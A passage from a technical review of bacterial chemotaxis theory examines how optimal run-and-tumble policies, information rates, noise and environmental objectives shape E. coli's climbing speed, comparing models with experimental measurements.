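Strong and colleagues began with a cell that always knows its angle to a steady, uniform gradient, and the objective is to climb that gradient as fast as possible. The cell swims at a fixed speed v. Brownian rotation turns it with a rotational diffusion constant D_r of 0.15 radians squared per second, so a heading lasts about 3 seconds. A tumble takes τ = 0.15 seconds on average and leaves the cell pointing in a random direction. Nothing the cell senses affects the tumble. *Chemotaxis when Bacteria Remember* supports this assumption with experiments which suggest that tumbles last equally long in all chemical surroundings.

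Brownian rotation has no memory, so the present angle contains everything the cell could know about its future heading. The policy therefore reduces to one number, the angle θ at which the cell gives up on a run and tumbles. To find the best θ, Strong and colleagues treated the headings of many cells like heat spreading over a sphere. Running cells diffuse across the sphere, disappear when they reach θ, and reappear at random within the allowed region after tumbling. The result is

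climbing speed/v = S²/[2D_r·τ − 2S − 2 ln(1 − S)], with S = sin²(θ/2),

where S is also the fraction of all directions that the cell accepts. With the values above, the formula gives:

| Threshold (degrees off course) | Time spent tumbling | Climbing speed/swimming speed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 91% | 0.09 |
| 60 | 37% | 0.52 |
| 78 | 17% | 0.60 |
| 90 | 10% | 0.58 |
| 120 | 3% | 0.43 |

The optimal cutoff for tumbling is a heading 78 degrees from the gradient, so a cell should keep swimming even when it detects that it is moving almost perpendicular to the gradient. It is still making a little progress, Brownian rotation may improve its heading, and a tumble takes time and may turn it down the gradient. A cell that accepted only headings within 30 degrees of the gradient would spend most of its time tumbling, because few random directions are that good.

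Climbing speed changes little near the best threshold. Strong and colleagues round the threshold to 90 degrees, which lowers the speed by only 3 per cent and gives a simple policy of running while the concentration rises and tumbling when it falls. The cell then needs almost no information about how steep the gradient is. If its estimate of the steepness is uncertain, or if fast noise disturbs its reading, it should keep running when the concentration is falling slightly.

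A threshold of 90 degrees also implies that the cell tumbles about 10 per cent of the time, as real cells do. This agreement is only weak evidence that cells follow the policy, because thresholds that are almost equally good give values from 10 to 17 per cent, and because a swimming E. coli rarely has information as good as the policy assumes.

### Acting on weak evidence

In a shallow gradient the cell cannot tell its angle from moment to moment. Strong and colleagues assumed that it weights past changes in concentration with a filter F(t), adds them up, and tumbles when the total falls below a threshold. They solved for the best filter and the best threshold together. Apart from its first few milliseconds, the filter is approximately

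F(t) = exp(−t/T) − exp(−kt), with k = 2D_r + r,

where t is how long ago the change occurred and r is the average tumble rate. The rate k describes how quickly the cell loses its heading through rotation and tumbling. T is a much longer time, inversely proportional to the steepness of the gradient.

The long time T is useful because the cell has to compare the recent concentration with a baseline, and a baseline averaged over a longer period contains less noise. In a steep gradient the baseline goes out of date sooner, so the best memory is shorter. Berg and Purcell expected the memory to last about as long as the cell keeps a heading. Strong and colleagues found that this holds for moderate signals, but that the memory should last much longer for weak ones.

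The predicted response to a brief pulse of attractant is the derivative of F, which has a positive lobe followed by a long, shallow negative one of equal area. The measured response extends about 4 seconds into the past, longer than a heading lasts, but lacks the prediction's very long tail. Strong and colleagues did not find this surprising, since the tail adds little to climbing speed and a long, accurate memory is hard to build. The measured curve also contains a component that decays at about 1 per second, close to the predicted k. But they calculated k using the measured tumble rate, which the theory does not predict.

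In the theory, the best rate is 0.17 tumbles per second if each tumble completely randomises the heading. Real tumbles preserve part of the old direction, so the cell needs more of them, and the best rate rises to 0.37 per second. Freely swimming cells tumbled about 1.2 times per second. Their headings changed by only 23 degrees on average during a run, so the cells were ending runs well before they lost their direction.

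Strong and colleagues doubted that errors in the rotation constant or the tumble angle could explain a threefold gap. They suggested that the cells might behave differently because the solution contained no attractant. In a uniform serine solution, runs were about three times as long, close to the prediction, but aspartate did not have this effect. The theory also predicts that a cell's tumble rate should be roughly proportional to its rotational diffusion constant. Large cells, which Brownian motion turns more slowly, should therefore tumble less often than small ones. A tracking experiment could test this even if the gradients the species evolved in are unknown.

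### Whether an ideal cell behaves at random

Strong and colleagues also argued that an ideal cell adds no randomness of its own. If a tumble would raise the cell's expected progress, given its evidence so far, the cell should always tumble; otherwise it should always keep running. Two identical cells with the same evidence would therefore act alike, and runs would vary in length only because molecules bind to receptors at random and Brownian motion turns the cells.

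This conflicts with the standard account of the flagellar motor, in which the cell's past sets only the probability per second that a motor changes direction, so two cells with the same past would tumble at different times.

Run lengths cannot settle whether cells switch at random or tumble when some quantity crosses a threshold. Supporters of random switching had pointed to the exponential distribution of run lengths, arguing that a threshold would produce a much heavier tail. Strong and colleagues showed that this is true if the quantity wanders without limit, but that a quantity with finite memory generally crosses a threshold at intervals with an exponential tail. With a threshold of 90 degrees and perfect information, the distribution of run lengths is already close to exponential.

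Having several motors further complicates the decision to tumble. A single motor on a cell fixed to glass turns clockwise nearly half the time. Suppose a swimming cell has five motors, each turning clockwise 40 per cent of the time, and one clockwise motor is enough to break up the flagellar bundle. If the motors acted independently, the cell would run only 8 per cent of the time, when all five turned counterclockwise, but real cells run about 90 per cent of the time. Strong and colleagues inferred that the motors must coordinate somehow, and that pooling their signals would average out much of the individual randomness.

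Pooling may make swimming more predictable than the behaviour of one motor, but each motor still switches partly at random, so E. coli does not follow the deterministic policy exactly. Whether this counts against its optimality depends on whether the cell can use its entire record and control its motors precisely without penalty, as the argument assumes. Two later models omit this assumption.

### Paying for control

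In their second 2021 paper, Nakamura and Kobayashi solved the estimation and decision problems together. Their cell moves along a line and tumbles instantaneously, reversing direction half the time. It maximises its expected displacement up the gradient, counting distant future progress for less, minus a cost of control. The cost measures how far the pattern of tumbles departs from tumbling at a constant reference rate R₀. For a tumble rate R that changes over time, the cost accumulates at an average rate of

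R·log(R/R₀) − R + R₀,

which is zero when R = R₀ and rises as the cell departs from that rate in either direction.

The best policy separates into two steps. The optimal filter first turns the noisy record into Z, again the probability that the cell is heading down the gradient. A control function then converts Z into a tumble rate:

R(Z) = R₀·exp[−β(Z − ½)·dV/dZ].

V(Z) is the future progress that a cell with belief Z can expect, minus the cost of control, and β is the weight of progress relative to that cost. V falls as Z rises, because a cell that is more likely to be heading the wrong way can expect less progress. The exponent is therefore positive when Z is above one half and negative when it is below. It roughly measures how much the cell would gain by switching to a random heading.

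With a large penalty on control, the tumble rate changes gradually with belief. As the penalty shrinks, the function steepens and approaches Strong and colleagues' switch between running and tumbling. The quality of the evidence hardly affects the function's shape, because Z already accounts for uncertainty. Poor evidence keeps Z near one half, which keeps the tumble rate near R₀. A cell could therefore use one fixed connection between kinase activity and motors in both clear and noisy conditions.

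The reference tumble rate also has an optimum. Frequent tumbles leave little time to collect evidence about each heading, while rare tumbles prolong runs in bad directions. Because each tumble makes earlier evidence less relevant, the control policy also determines how quickly the filter should discount old evidence. Nakamura and Kobayashi's earlier model treated the tumble rate as fixed.

The model's cost of control was chosen partly for mathematical convenience, and nobody has measured it in E. coli. The parameters that best fit the adaptation data imply a planning horizon of about 110 seconds, but the data do not test that horizon independently. The model also does not yet predict motor behaviour directly, because it treats tumbles as instantaneous.

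### Why turn abruptly

Both theories assume that cells tumble. Betancourt, Leighton and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete turn strategies emerge in information-limited navigation*, asked whether a cell with little information should turn abruptly or adjust its course gradually. They maximised climbing speed for each value of i, the information that a cell's turns contain about its heading, in nats per second. For a cell that tumbles, i has the same mathematical form as Nakamura and Kobayashi's control cost, with R₀ as the average tumble rate.

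Gradual steering beats tumbling at every information rate if the cell can tell whether the gradient lies to its left or its right. E. coli cannot, because it senses only how fast the concentration changes along its path, and that rate is the same whether it is heading 40 degrees to the left of the gradient or 40 degrees to the right. Without this knowledge, a cell that steers gradually does best by always turning the same way, a little more slowly when its heading is good.

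In two dimensions, with scarce information, the best climbing speeds as fractions of swimming speed are:

| Strategy | Climbing speed |
|---|---|
| Steering without knowing left from right | √(i/8D_r) |
| Tumbling to a random heading | √(i/4D_r) |
| Reversing direction | √(i/2D_r) |

Tumbling thus needs half as much information as blind steering for the same speed, and reversing needs a quarter as much. In three dimensions blind steering is far worse, because the cell also rolls about its own axis, which keeps changing the direction of its turn. The published approximations for climbing speed are √(i/6D_r) for reversing and i/(8D_r) for steering. At 0.01 bits per second, a typical rate for E. coli in a shallow gradient, a reversing cell would climb about 15 times as fast as a steering one.

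The scarce-information policy also looks nothing like a fixed threshold. The best tumble rate in two dimensions is

D_r[1 − √(4i/D_r)·cos θ],

so when i is a hundredth of D_r, the rate varies by only 20 per cent either side of its average. As information becomes plentiful, the policy approaches the threshold rule of 1998. Random tumbling with a slightly adjustable rate is therefore the best way to use a tumble when the cell has little information to act on.

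Reversing works best when information is scarce, because it turns a bad heading into an equally good one. It doesn't improve a sideways heading, so in two dimensions a reversing cell's average speed up the gradient can never exceed 64 per cent of its swimming speed. Right-angle turns work best at intermediate information rates, and tumbles at high ones. When Betancourt and colleagues allowed any mixture of turn angles, the optimal mixture always used a small set of distinct angles. With the least information it used only reversals, and as information increased it added turns of about 90 degrees and then more angles.

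E. coli gathers little information, so according to the scarce-information theory it should reverse instead of tumbling. In this theory, the best climbing speed for a given amount of information is proportional to √z, where z is one minus the average cosine of the turn angle. The value of z is 2 for a reversal, 1 for a tumble in a random direction and about ½ for E. coli, whose tumbles tend to preserve the old direction. E. coli would therefore climb twice as fast on the same information if it reversed, but the theory does not cover whether its flagella could do this.

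Extended to three dimensions, the same theory gives a best tumble rate of 2D_r/z, or 0.6 per second for E. coli's tumbles. Tumbling at 1.2 per second lowers climbing speed by only about 6 per cent, provided that the information rate stays the same. The large discrepancy in tumble rate that Strong and colleagues found may therefore have little effect on climbing speed.

Betancourt and colleagues left out memory, which real bacteria need to detect a gradient, and did not try to fit any particular species. One qualitative parallel is Vibrio cholerae, which combines reversals with sharp flicks when it swims fast but only reverses when it swims slowly.

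### Climbing, staying and guaranteed uptake

So far we have assumed that the cell is trying to climb as fast as possible in an endless, steady gradient. Real gradients end, and the cell may gain more from staying near the top than from arriving quickly. E. coli's response to a short pulse gives the past second a positive weight and the three seconds before it a negative one. Researchers have worked out what several objectives imply for this response.

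The simplest objective is the fastest climb. The basic formula comes from de Gennes (2004), in *Chemotaxis*. Suppose that runs last τ on average, and that R(t) describes how strongly a concentration met t seconds ago suppresses tumbling now. In a gradient that rises by c′ per unit distance, the climbing speed is

v²·τ·c′·∫ R(t)·exp(−t/τ) dt.

The formula gives every past reading a positive weight, with the largest weights on the latest readings. A cell heading up and a cell heading down from the same starting point meet increasingly different concentrations until they tumble, so the latest reading best distinguishes the two. In *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise*, Clark and Grant held the response's overall size fixed and found that R should be proportional to exp(−t/τ), a single positive lobe. The measured negative lobe would only slow the cell down.

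With a purely positive memory, a cell heading down the gradient is less likely to tumble than one passing it on the way up, because it has recently met higher concentrations. In a closed space, cells that start together first drift up the gradient, but once they reach the boundaries they accumulate where attractant is scarce.

If the goal is instead to concentrate the settled population where attractant is plentiful, the best response is a single negative lobe, strongest at 1.4τ. It makes cells that have been in high concentrations tumble more, so those heading down the gradient turn back. However, cells with this response initially drift down the gradient.

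Clark and Grant therefore maximised climbing plus A times accumulation, which gives

R(t) ∝ exp(−t/τ)·[1 − A(t/τ + t²/2τ²)].

This curve has a short positive lobe and a longer negative one. A is set to ½ so that the two areas cancel. Otherwise, run lengths would depend on the background concentration and could become uselessly short or long. Fitting the curve to the measured response with A and τ free gave A = 0.56 and τ = 0.9 seconds.

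The fit is good in outline, but we can infer little from it about how much weight the cell gives each goal. A came from the requirement that the cell adapt to a constant background, so recovering a value near ½ mainly confirms that E. coli adapts. The compromise also favours climbing, since the response with A = ½ keeps 77 per cent of the best possible climbing score but only 6 per cent of the best accumulation score. The fitted curve crosses zero at 1.0 seconds, as the measured one does, but reaches its minimum at 2.1 seconds instead of 1.5.

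Celani and Vergassola assume that the cell cannot predict its environment, and they look for the response with the highest guaranteed uptake of attractant. This can differ from the response with the highest average uptake. Suppose one response collects 10 units in one environment and 1 in another, while a second collects 4 and 3. If both environments are equally common, the first response collects more on average, but the second guarantees at least 3 units instead of 1.

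Vergassola reports in *Bacterial strategies for chemotaxis response* that the measured response has the best worst-case performance. Its two lobes follow from optimizing for the worst case, and adaptation protects the cell against unpredictable surroundings. On this view, adaptation did not evolve mainly to let the cell work over a wide range of concentrations. *Bacterial chemotaxis as a game against nature* attributes the response to evolution in "hostile natural environments".

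The drawback of this objective is that selection does not obviously favor the best worst-case performance. A genotype that does badly in an environment its descendants almost never meet may still spread. A worst-case guarantee matters most if bad environments are common or if one of them can wipe out a lineage, and we cannot tell from the pulse response whether either is true.

| Objective | Best response to a pulse | Comparison with E. coli |
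|---|---|---|
| Fastest climb, fixed response size | One positive lobe | Lacks the negative lobe |
| Fastest climb, weak signal and receptor noise | Positive lobe, then a very long negative one | Similar at about 1 second; E. coli's memory is shorter |
| Strongest accumulation at high concentrations | One negative lobe | Lacks the positive lobe |
| Climbing and accumulation, with adaptation | Two lobes of equal area | Same zero crossing; later minimum |
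| Highest guaranteed uptake | Two lobes | Reported to match |

Three different objectives lead to the same two-lobed shape, so we cannot tell from the shape which one selection favoured. In two of the calculations, the two lobes have equal areas because of an initial assumption. Clark and Grant required equal areas, and Strong and colleagues used a filter that acts only on changes in concentration.

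The theories' predictions differ more when conditions change. If the noisy-climbing theory is right about how E. coli adjusts its filter, the cell's memory should lengthen in shallower gradients. Experimenters could look for this in swimming cells that had adapted to gradients of different steepness. Clark and Grant predict that mutants with purely positive responses, such as those without CheR and CheB, will first climb and then settle at low concentrations. For normal cells that climb a linear gradient at 1 micrometre a second, they predict that the settled population thins out over about 5 millimetres. However, these experiments would test how a response leads to movement, not whether selection weighted climbing and accumulation in the proportions assumed.

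Godány, Khatri and Goldstein (2017), in *Optimal chemotactic responses in stochastic environments*, simulated cells that compare the present concentration with a long-term average. These "speculators" tumble persistently when conditions are better than average and swim away when they are worse. This is roughly the opposite of E. coli's response, which is to tumble less after a rise in attractant. The speculators did as well as cells using E. coli's strategy where food was patchy and changed slowly, and their response accounts for experiments on another bacterium, Rhodobacter sphaeroides. An argument that E. coli's response is optimal therefore needs some evidence that its surroundings change too quickly, or have too simple a layout, for speculation to work.

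### Obstacles

In soil, mucus and gels, obstacles stop cells mid-run, which changes the best run length. In *Optimal chemotactic navigation in disordered landscapes*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) let E. coli spread through agar gels of three densities. The bacteria created their own gradients by consuming nutrients. Every 24 hours, the researchers moved cells from the leading edge to a fresh plate, repeating this 40 times over about 500 generations. The populations evolved to spread faster without growing faster. When the researchers later measured the evolved cells in liquid, those from denser gels had shorter runs.

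Bai and colleagues then built a strain whose run length they could set with a chemical that controls production of CheZ. In each gel, the strain's spreading speed rose with run length up to an optimum and then fell. Competition experiments indicated that the optimal run length was shorter in the denser gel, consistent with the evolved strains, although one figure caption has the opposite order.

An obvious explanation is that tumbles free trapped cells. By labelling the flagella, the researchers could distinguish a tumbling cell from one whose flagella were still bundled but which the gel was holding in place. Trapped cells mostly escaped without tumbling and kept roughly their old direction. The model that Bai and colleagues propose instead rests on a trade-off. Longer runs let a cell explore faster, but when traps end most runs, the cell has less influence over how long its good runs last.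 If traps interrupt runs after an average time T_a and hold the cell for T_b, and a tumble lasts τ, the best average run time in the absence of traps is

T_a·√[τ/(T_a + T_b)].

For example, with T_a = 2 seconds, T_b = 1 second and τ = 0.15 seconds, the best run time is 0.45 seconds. If traps are twice as frequent, it falls to 0.27 seconds.

The experimenters set the objective themselves by selecting the cells that had travelled furthest, so they didn't have to guess what evolution had rewarded. Their results may also explain why Strong and colleagues found the tumble rate too high. Strong and colleagues used a cell in open liquid as their standard, and a cell adapted to a crowded habitat would seem to tumble too often there. This explanation is uncertain because we don't know how crowded the habitats of E. coli's ancestors were.

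### Variation between cells

If the best policy differs between environments, a population whose cells behave differently could do well in several of them. Genetically identical E. coli behave differently because each cell makes and inherits slightly different numbers of signalling proteins. Frankel, Pontius and colleagues (2014), in *Adaptability of non-genetic diversity in bacterial chemotaxis*, simulated single cells searching for food and colonising new sites. Different environments favoured different behaviours. When cells had limited time to navigate, a population facing varied environments did best with a mixture of behaviours.

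Such a hedge can make a lineage grow faster. Suppose two environments are equally common. Cells of type A triple in number in the first and halve in the second, while cells of type B do the reverse. A lineage of only A cells grows on average by a factor of √(3 × ½) = 1.22 per generation. A lineage that produces equal numbers of both types every generation grows by a factor of (3 + ½)/2 = 1.75 in either environment. Because the mix protects the lineage, individual cells don't need to play safe, whereas under the guaranteed-uptake objective they do.

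Variation can matter even in a single environment, if performance depends on a trait nonlinearly. It raises average performance where the curve of performance against the trait bends upwards, because a few excellent cells more than make up for the poor ones, and lowers the average where the curve bends downwards. Waite, Frankel and colleagues built a microfluidic device that recorded both the behaviour and the climbing performance of tens of thousands of freely swimming cells (*Non‐genetic diversity modulates population performance*, 2016). In *Steady-state running rate sets the speed and accuracy of accumulation* (Voliotis, Rosko and colleagues, 2022), the relevant trait is how often cells run when nothing is changing, which affects how quickly and how precisely a population gathers.

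Variation alone is weak evidence of hedging, because random protein production would make cells differ whether or not the differences helped them. Stronger evidence would show that selection can adjust the amount of variation and does so in the direction the environment favours. Frankel and colleagues show in simulation that mutations in gene regulation could adjust the amount by changing how protein levels vary between cells, and they propose experiments to test this. Moore, Kamino and Emonet (2021), in *Non-Genetic Diversity in Chemosensing and Chemotactic Behavior*, review mechanisms that change the amount of variation when the environment changes. A hedging strategy would need such mechanisms if the environment shifted between predictable and unpredictable periods.

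## From information to climbing speed

A cell with poor information may climb slowly even if it acts as well as possible. To judge its actions separately from its senses, we have to compare it with an ideal cell that has the same information. In 2021, Mattingly and colleagues calculated the highest climbing speed that a given information rate allows and found that E. coli reaches about two thirds of it.

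### The least information a given speed requires

The calculation uses rate-distortion theory, which gives the least information needed to perform a task to a given standard. Engineers first applied it to compression. For example, recording a long series of fair coin tosses without error takes one bit per toss, but 0.53 bits per toss are enough if one record in ten may be wrong. When the standard is a bacterium's climbing speed, the theory gives the lowest information rate at which the cell can reach a given speed, or equivalently the highest speed it can reach at a given rate.

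Only information that flows from the signal to the cell's behaviour can help the cell climb. Transfer entropy measures this flow as the amount by which the signal's past improves predictions of the behaviour, beyond what the behaviour's own past reveals. The total information rate between signal and behaviour also includes the transfer entropy in the opposite direction. Because the cell's own swimming produces the signal, Mattingly and colleagues based their limit only on the transfer entropy from signal to behaviour.

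The form of the limit follows from a short calculation. Suppose that a cell in a shallow gradient tumbles at the rate

λ(1 − ε·cos θ),

where θ is the angle between its heading and the gradient, λ is its average tumble rate while running, and ε is a small number that describes how strongly it responds. Climbing speed is proportional to ε, because the response lengthens runs up the gradient and shortens runs down it. The information in the tumbles is proportional to ε². It has the same form as Nakamura and Kobayashi's control cost, which for small changes in the tumble rate equals ½λε²cos²θ. Averaged over all directions, this is λε²/6 natural units per second of running. A cell that responds half as strongly thus climbs half as fast but needs only a quarter of the information.

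Eliminating ε gives the square-root law:

climbing speed/v ≤ F·√(0.69·İ/12D_r), with F = zλ/(zλ + 2D_r) · √(8D_r·P/λ).

Here v is the swimming speed, İ is the information rate in bits per second, D_r is the rotational diffusion constant, P is the fraction of time spent running, and z is one minus the average cosine of the turn angle. Mattingly and colleagues showed that the best response depends only on the present signal s. A real cell has to estimate s by comparing concentrations over time, so it cannot respond this way, but its climbing speed still cannot exceed the limit.

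F lies between 0 and 1 and describes how well the cell's pattern of runs and tumbles suits climbing. Its measured value for a typical cell was 0.531, which makes the limit approximately 0.61·√İ. A cell that gets 0.01 bits per second can therefore climb at up to about 6 per cent of its swimming speed.

The best run-and-tumble swimmer would have F = 1 and tumble only as often as Brownian rotation changes its heading. With the same information, it could climb almost twice as fast as the limit for a typical E. coli. The penalty for frequent tumbling is much larger here than the earlier estimate of 6 per cent, mainly because the published figures imply a D_r of about 0.044 rad²/s, less than a third of the value used then.

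### The measured climbing efficiency

To measure climbing speed, the researchers filmed cells in a channel 1 millimetre long between two reservoirs. Both reservoirs contained at least 100 micromolar methylaspartate, a background at which the kinase responds to the logarithm of concentration. One reservoir contained slightly more than the other, which produced gradients of 0.1 to 0.4 per millimetre. The reservoirs held the same density of cells, so that a net flow of cells from a crowded side would not be mistaken for climbing. The researchers recorded more than 100,000 seconds of tracks for each gradient.

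Climbing speed rose in proportion to the steepness g, by 4.30 micrometres a second for each unit of g. The information rate was (0.22 ± 0.03)g² bits per second. This estimate combines the swimming statistics with separate FRET measurements on cells stuck to glass, using 442 cells for the response and 262 for the noise.

| Gradient steepness (1/mm) | Information in kinase activity (bits/s) | Highest possible climbing speed (micrometres/s) | Measured climbing speed (micrometres/s) |
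|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 0.2 | 0.009 | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | 0.020 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 0.4 | 0.035 | 2.6 | 1.7 |

These values come from the fitted relations. The climbing efficiency, the measured speed divided by the highest possible speed, is 0.66 ± 0.05. It is the same in every gradient because both speeds are proportional to g. The highest possible speed is proportional to g because it grows as the square root of the information, which grows as g².

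E. coli climbs at 0.66 of the ideal speed for its information rate. Because the ideal speed scales with the square root of that rate, an ideal cell could climb as fast as E. coli with only 0.66², or 44 per cent, of the information in E. coli's kinase activity. However, the 2021 information rate includes some information about past signals, which does not help the cell climb. At 1 micromolar aspartate, about 75 to 90 per cent of the information concerns the present signal. If the same share applies here, E. coli's speed efficiency is about 0.70 to 0.76 when only useful information is counted.

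The measurement also compares the average speed of a whole population with the limit for a cell with median properties. If a minority of cells climb exceptionally fast, the typical cell's efficiency is lower than 0.66. The experiments could not test this because a cell stuck to glass for FRET cannot swim up a gradient.

### Information at the motors

The speed measurements also give a lower bound on how much information reaches the motors. The square-root law applies to the information in the tumbles, so a cell that climbs at 66 per cent of the limit set by its kinase must pass at least 44 per cent of the kinase's information on to its tumbles. This is a surprisingly high fraction for motors that switch at random between two directions.

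*Quantification of Information Flow by Dual Reporter System* studies the motors directly, using recordings of two motors on the same cell. Both motors respond to the same CheY, so how often they turn the same way at the same time indicates how far the cell's internal state controls them. For example, suppose each motor spends half its time turning each way. If the motors were independent, they would agree half the time. If they agree 80 per cent of the time, then by this method one motor's direction carries between 0.43 and 0.87 bits of information about the internal state.

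In three cells with a working pathway, the lower estimates ranged from 0.1 to 0.4 bits and the upper ones from 0.5 to 0.8 bits. In three mutants without the adaptation enzymes CheR and CheB, even the upper estimate was below 0.2 bits. The agreement between motors in normal cells is therefore unlikely to come mainly from the fluid that connects them.

The same work estimates that the sensory side of the pathway holds at most 0.04 bits of information about the cell's direction in gradients of up to 0.4 per millimetre. The motors therefore seem able to transmit far more information than the sensory side provides, and could become a bottleneck only in gradients as steep as 2 per millimetre.

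But the motor estimate includes information about the cell's whole internal state, even its random fluctuations, and a motor could follow those fluctuations while carrying little information about the gradient. Climbing speed is better evidence that useful information reaches the motor, because fluctuations unrelated to the gradient cannot make the cell drift up it.

### Climbing without knowing the direction

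At 0.01 bits per second, a cell would need 100 seconds to collect the one bit it needs to distinguish heading up from heading down. It loses its heading in about a second, so it can never collect that bit about any one run. It can still climb because the small biases in its runs add up over many runs.

In the 2021 experiments, a gradient of about 0.21 per millimetre supplied 0.01 bits per second, and cells climbed it at about 0.9 micrometres a second. To reach this speed, a cell only needs to tumble about 15 per cent less often than average when it is heading straight up, and 15 per cent more often when it is heading straight down. Most of its movement is still random. The measured swimming statistics give a diffusion constant of about 180 square micrometres per second for the random walk, from which we can estimate the cell's progress in a gradient that extends far enough:

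| Time | Average distance climbed (micrometres) | Typical random displacement (micrometres) | Chance of being above the starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 9 | 57 | 56% |
| 1 minute | 55 | 150 | 65% |
| 10 minutes | 550 | 470 | 88% |
| 1 hour | 3,300 | 1,100 | 99.8% |

The drift grows in proportion to time, while the random displacement grows as the square root of time. The two become equal after about 7 minutes.

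Endres (2026), in *Robust chemotaxis beyond sensing limits*, gives a simplified form of the limit that makes the connection with information clear:

(climbing speed)² ≤ 2·D_eff·İ,

where D_eff is the diffusion constant of the random walk and İ is now in natural units per second. The drift catches up with the random displacement after a time 2D_eff/(climbing speed)², which according to this limit is at least 1/İ. A cell therefore cannot make reliable progress before it has received about one natural unit of information, or 1.44 bits. At 0.01 bits per second, this takes at least 144 seconds. E. coli takes about three times as long because its efficiency is below 1 and its own rotation and imperfect tumbles waste some of the information.

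Berg and Purcell's single-run test was therefore too strict. The cell can rely on many runs without having to remember the results of earlier ones, because its position already reflects them.

### What a hundredfold gain would allow

The sensing ratio near 0.01 and the efficiency of 0.66 are compatible because they describe different stages. The first reflects how E. coli loses nearly all the information in molecule arrivals before it can affect kinase activity. The second reflects how much of the remaining information reaches the motors and helps the cell climb.

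Under the square-root law, a cell that used all of the information instead of 1 per cent of it would climb ten times as fast. With the more exact sensing ratio of 0.014, which applies to very shallow gradients, it would climb 8.5 times as fast.

The possible gain is smaller in steeper gradients, where the sensing ratio is higher. At 0.1 per millimetre, where the ratio is about a twenty-fifth, full use of the molecule arrivals would let the cell climb about five times as fast, at about 2 micrometres a second instead of 0.4. It would climb a millimetre in about 8 minutes instead of 39. At 0.4 per millimetre, the gain would be about threefold. A tenfold gain there would require the cell to climb at 17 micrometres a second, three quarters of its swimming speed. By Strong and colleagues' formula, even a cell with perfect knowledge of its heading could not climb that fast.

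Mattingly and colleagues simulated cells with access to every molecule arrival and compared them with cells that could use only E. coli's kinase activity, in five gradients from 0.05 to 0.4 per millimetre. The ideal cells climbed faster in all five, and the ratio of the speeds agreed well with the square root of the sensing ratio. In his commentary on the measurements, Endres describes the advantage as "few-fold". The law predicts this for gradients of this steepness, and it is consistent with the larger factor for very shallow ones.

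The agreement confirms the mathematics more than the biology, because both kinds of simulated cell follow the theory's own model of signal and noise and so cannot reveal a mechanism that the theory leaves out. Endres proposes that run-and-tumble swimming may itself protect cells from noise.

### Whether noise slows a cell down

Endres's argument starts from the fact that a bacterium does not choose its direction. After a tumble, every heading is roughly equally likely, and the cell can influence only how long the next run lasts. If runs up the gradient last 1.1 seconds and runs down it last 0.9 seconds, two runs in each direction give the cell a net 0.4 seconds of swimming up the gradient. If noise lengthens one run in each direction by 0.3 seconds and shortens the other by the same amount, the upward runs last 1.4 and 0.8 seconds and the downward runs last 1.2 and 0.6 seconds, so the net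 is still 0.4 seconds.

In two dimensions, the average result is

climbing speed/v = αg/2,

where α is the strength with which the cell adjusts its runs to the gradient. The noise does not appear, as long as it simply adds to the run length and does not depend on the heading. The result holds to first order in g, so it applies to shallow gradients. Endres concludes that losing most of the available information need not make a cell bad at chemotaxis.

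Slime moulds do not have this protection. In Endres's model, a Dictyostelium cell estimates the direction of the gradient across its body and then moves that way for a fixed distance. Errors to the left and right both reduce its progress, so they do not cancel. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, in radians, progress is multiplied by exp(−σ²/2), which is 0.87 for a standard deviation of 30 degrees and 0.29 for 90 degrees. When Endres plots the accuracy of Dictyostelium cells against the signal-to-noise ratio, measurements from different conditions fall on a single curve, but E. coli's climbing speeds do not. Those speeds depend mainly on the relative gradient g and change little with concentration within the range where a receptor responds to the logarithm of concentration.

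The argument does not conflict with the square-root law. Endres holds the cell's response fixed and considers the effect of increasing noise, while the law concerns the fastest response that a given amount of information permits. A cell with less noise could climb faster by responding more strongly, but reducing the noise without changing the response would not increase its climbing speed.

For example, suppose the signal changes a cell's tumble rate by up to 10 per cent and noise changes it by up to 50 per cent. If the noise became ten times weaker, the cell would not climb faster unless it also responded more strongly. The signal and noise together would now change the tumble rate by at most 15 per cent, so the cell could respond six times as strongly, and climb about six times as fast, before the total reached 90 per cent. The noisier cell cannot respond this strongly because its tumble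 rate would often hit zero and could fall no further, so the effects of noise would no longer cancel.

The law also limits how far Endres's result can extend. E. coli needs at least 44 per cent of the information now in its kinase activity to reach its present speed. When internal noise dominates, this information is inversely proportional to the variance of the noise. The variance could therefore grow to at most 2.3 times its present value before the cell had to slow down, even if the cell's response stayed the same.

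It is harder to tell how much of this protection real cells use. Endres notes that when internal noise dominates, the information theory also predicts a climbing speed that depends on g but not on arrival noise. He suggests that E. coli's speed may stay steady across concentrations either because internal noise is so strong that arrival noise hardly matters, or because swimming is robust to both. He favours robustness and cites Brumley and colleagues' work on Vibrio ordalii, in which climbing varied by only a few per cent across a wide range of noise levels. But changing the concentration mainly changes the arrival noise, so measuring speed at different concentrations cannot distinguish the two explanations. Endres suggests experiments that also vary internal noise, which could distinguish them if the cell's average response stayed the same.

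### Information flowing both ways

The 2021 limit includes only the information that flows from signal to behaviour. In 2026, two groups added back the flow from behaviour to signal, because a cell's movements determine what it senses next.

Das and ten Wolde (2026), in *Navigation driven by bidirectional information transmission between sensing and actuation*, derived an equation for climbing speed instead of an upper limit. Their feedforward information, T_FF, flows from the signal to the cell's internal output. Their feedback information, T_FB, flows from that output through the motors to the future signal. In shallow gradients and for a weak motor response,

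climbing speed/v₀ = 4·[ρ/(1 + ρ)]·√T_FF·√T_FB,

where v₀ is the typical size of the cell's velocity fluctuations along the gradient. Both kinds of information are rates multiplied by the relevant memory time. The ratio ρ compares how quickly the internal output returns to its resting level with how quickly the cell loses its velocity. A larger ρ makes the same information more useful, because a slow sensor reports headings that the cell has already abandoned.

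Endres's result follows from the equation. With a fixed response, stronger internal noise lowers T_FF because it hides the signal, but raises T_FB by the same factor because larger fluctuations move the motors more. The noise cancels from the product, so climbing speed stays the same. Some of T_FB consists of noise acting on the motors, so it is not a measure of what the cell has learnt about the gradient.

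Das and ten Wolde tested the equation on simulated E. coli in two gradients, varying how strongly the motors responded. It predicted the climbing speeds without adjustable parameters when the response was weak. When the response was very strong, T_FB kept rising but the cells climbed more slowly, because their motors amplified sensory noise. This supports the reconciliation of Endres with the square-root law, since noise limits how strongly a cell can usefully respond. The equation also predicts that mutants with different gains and noise levels will fall on the same curve once their information flows are known. Experimenters have yet to test this prediction.

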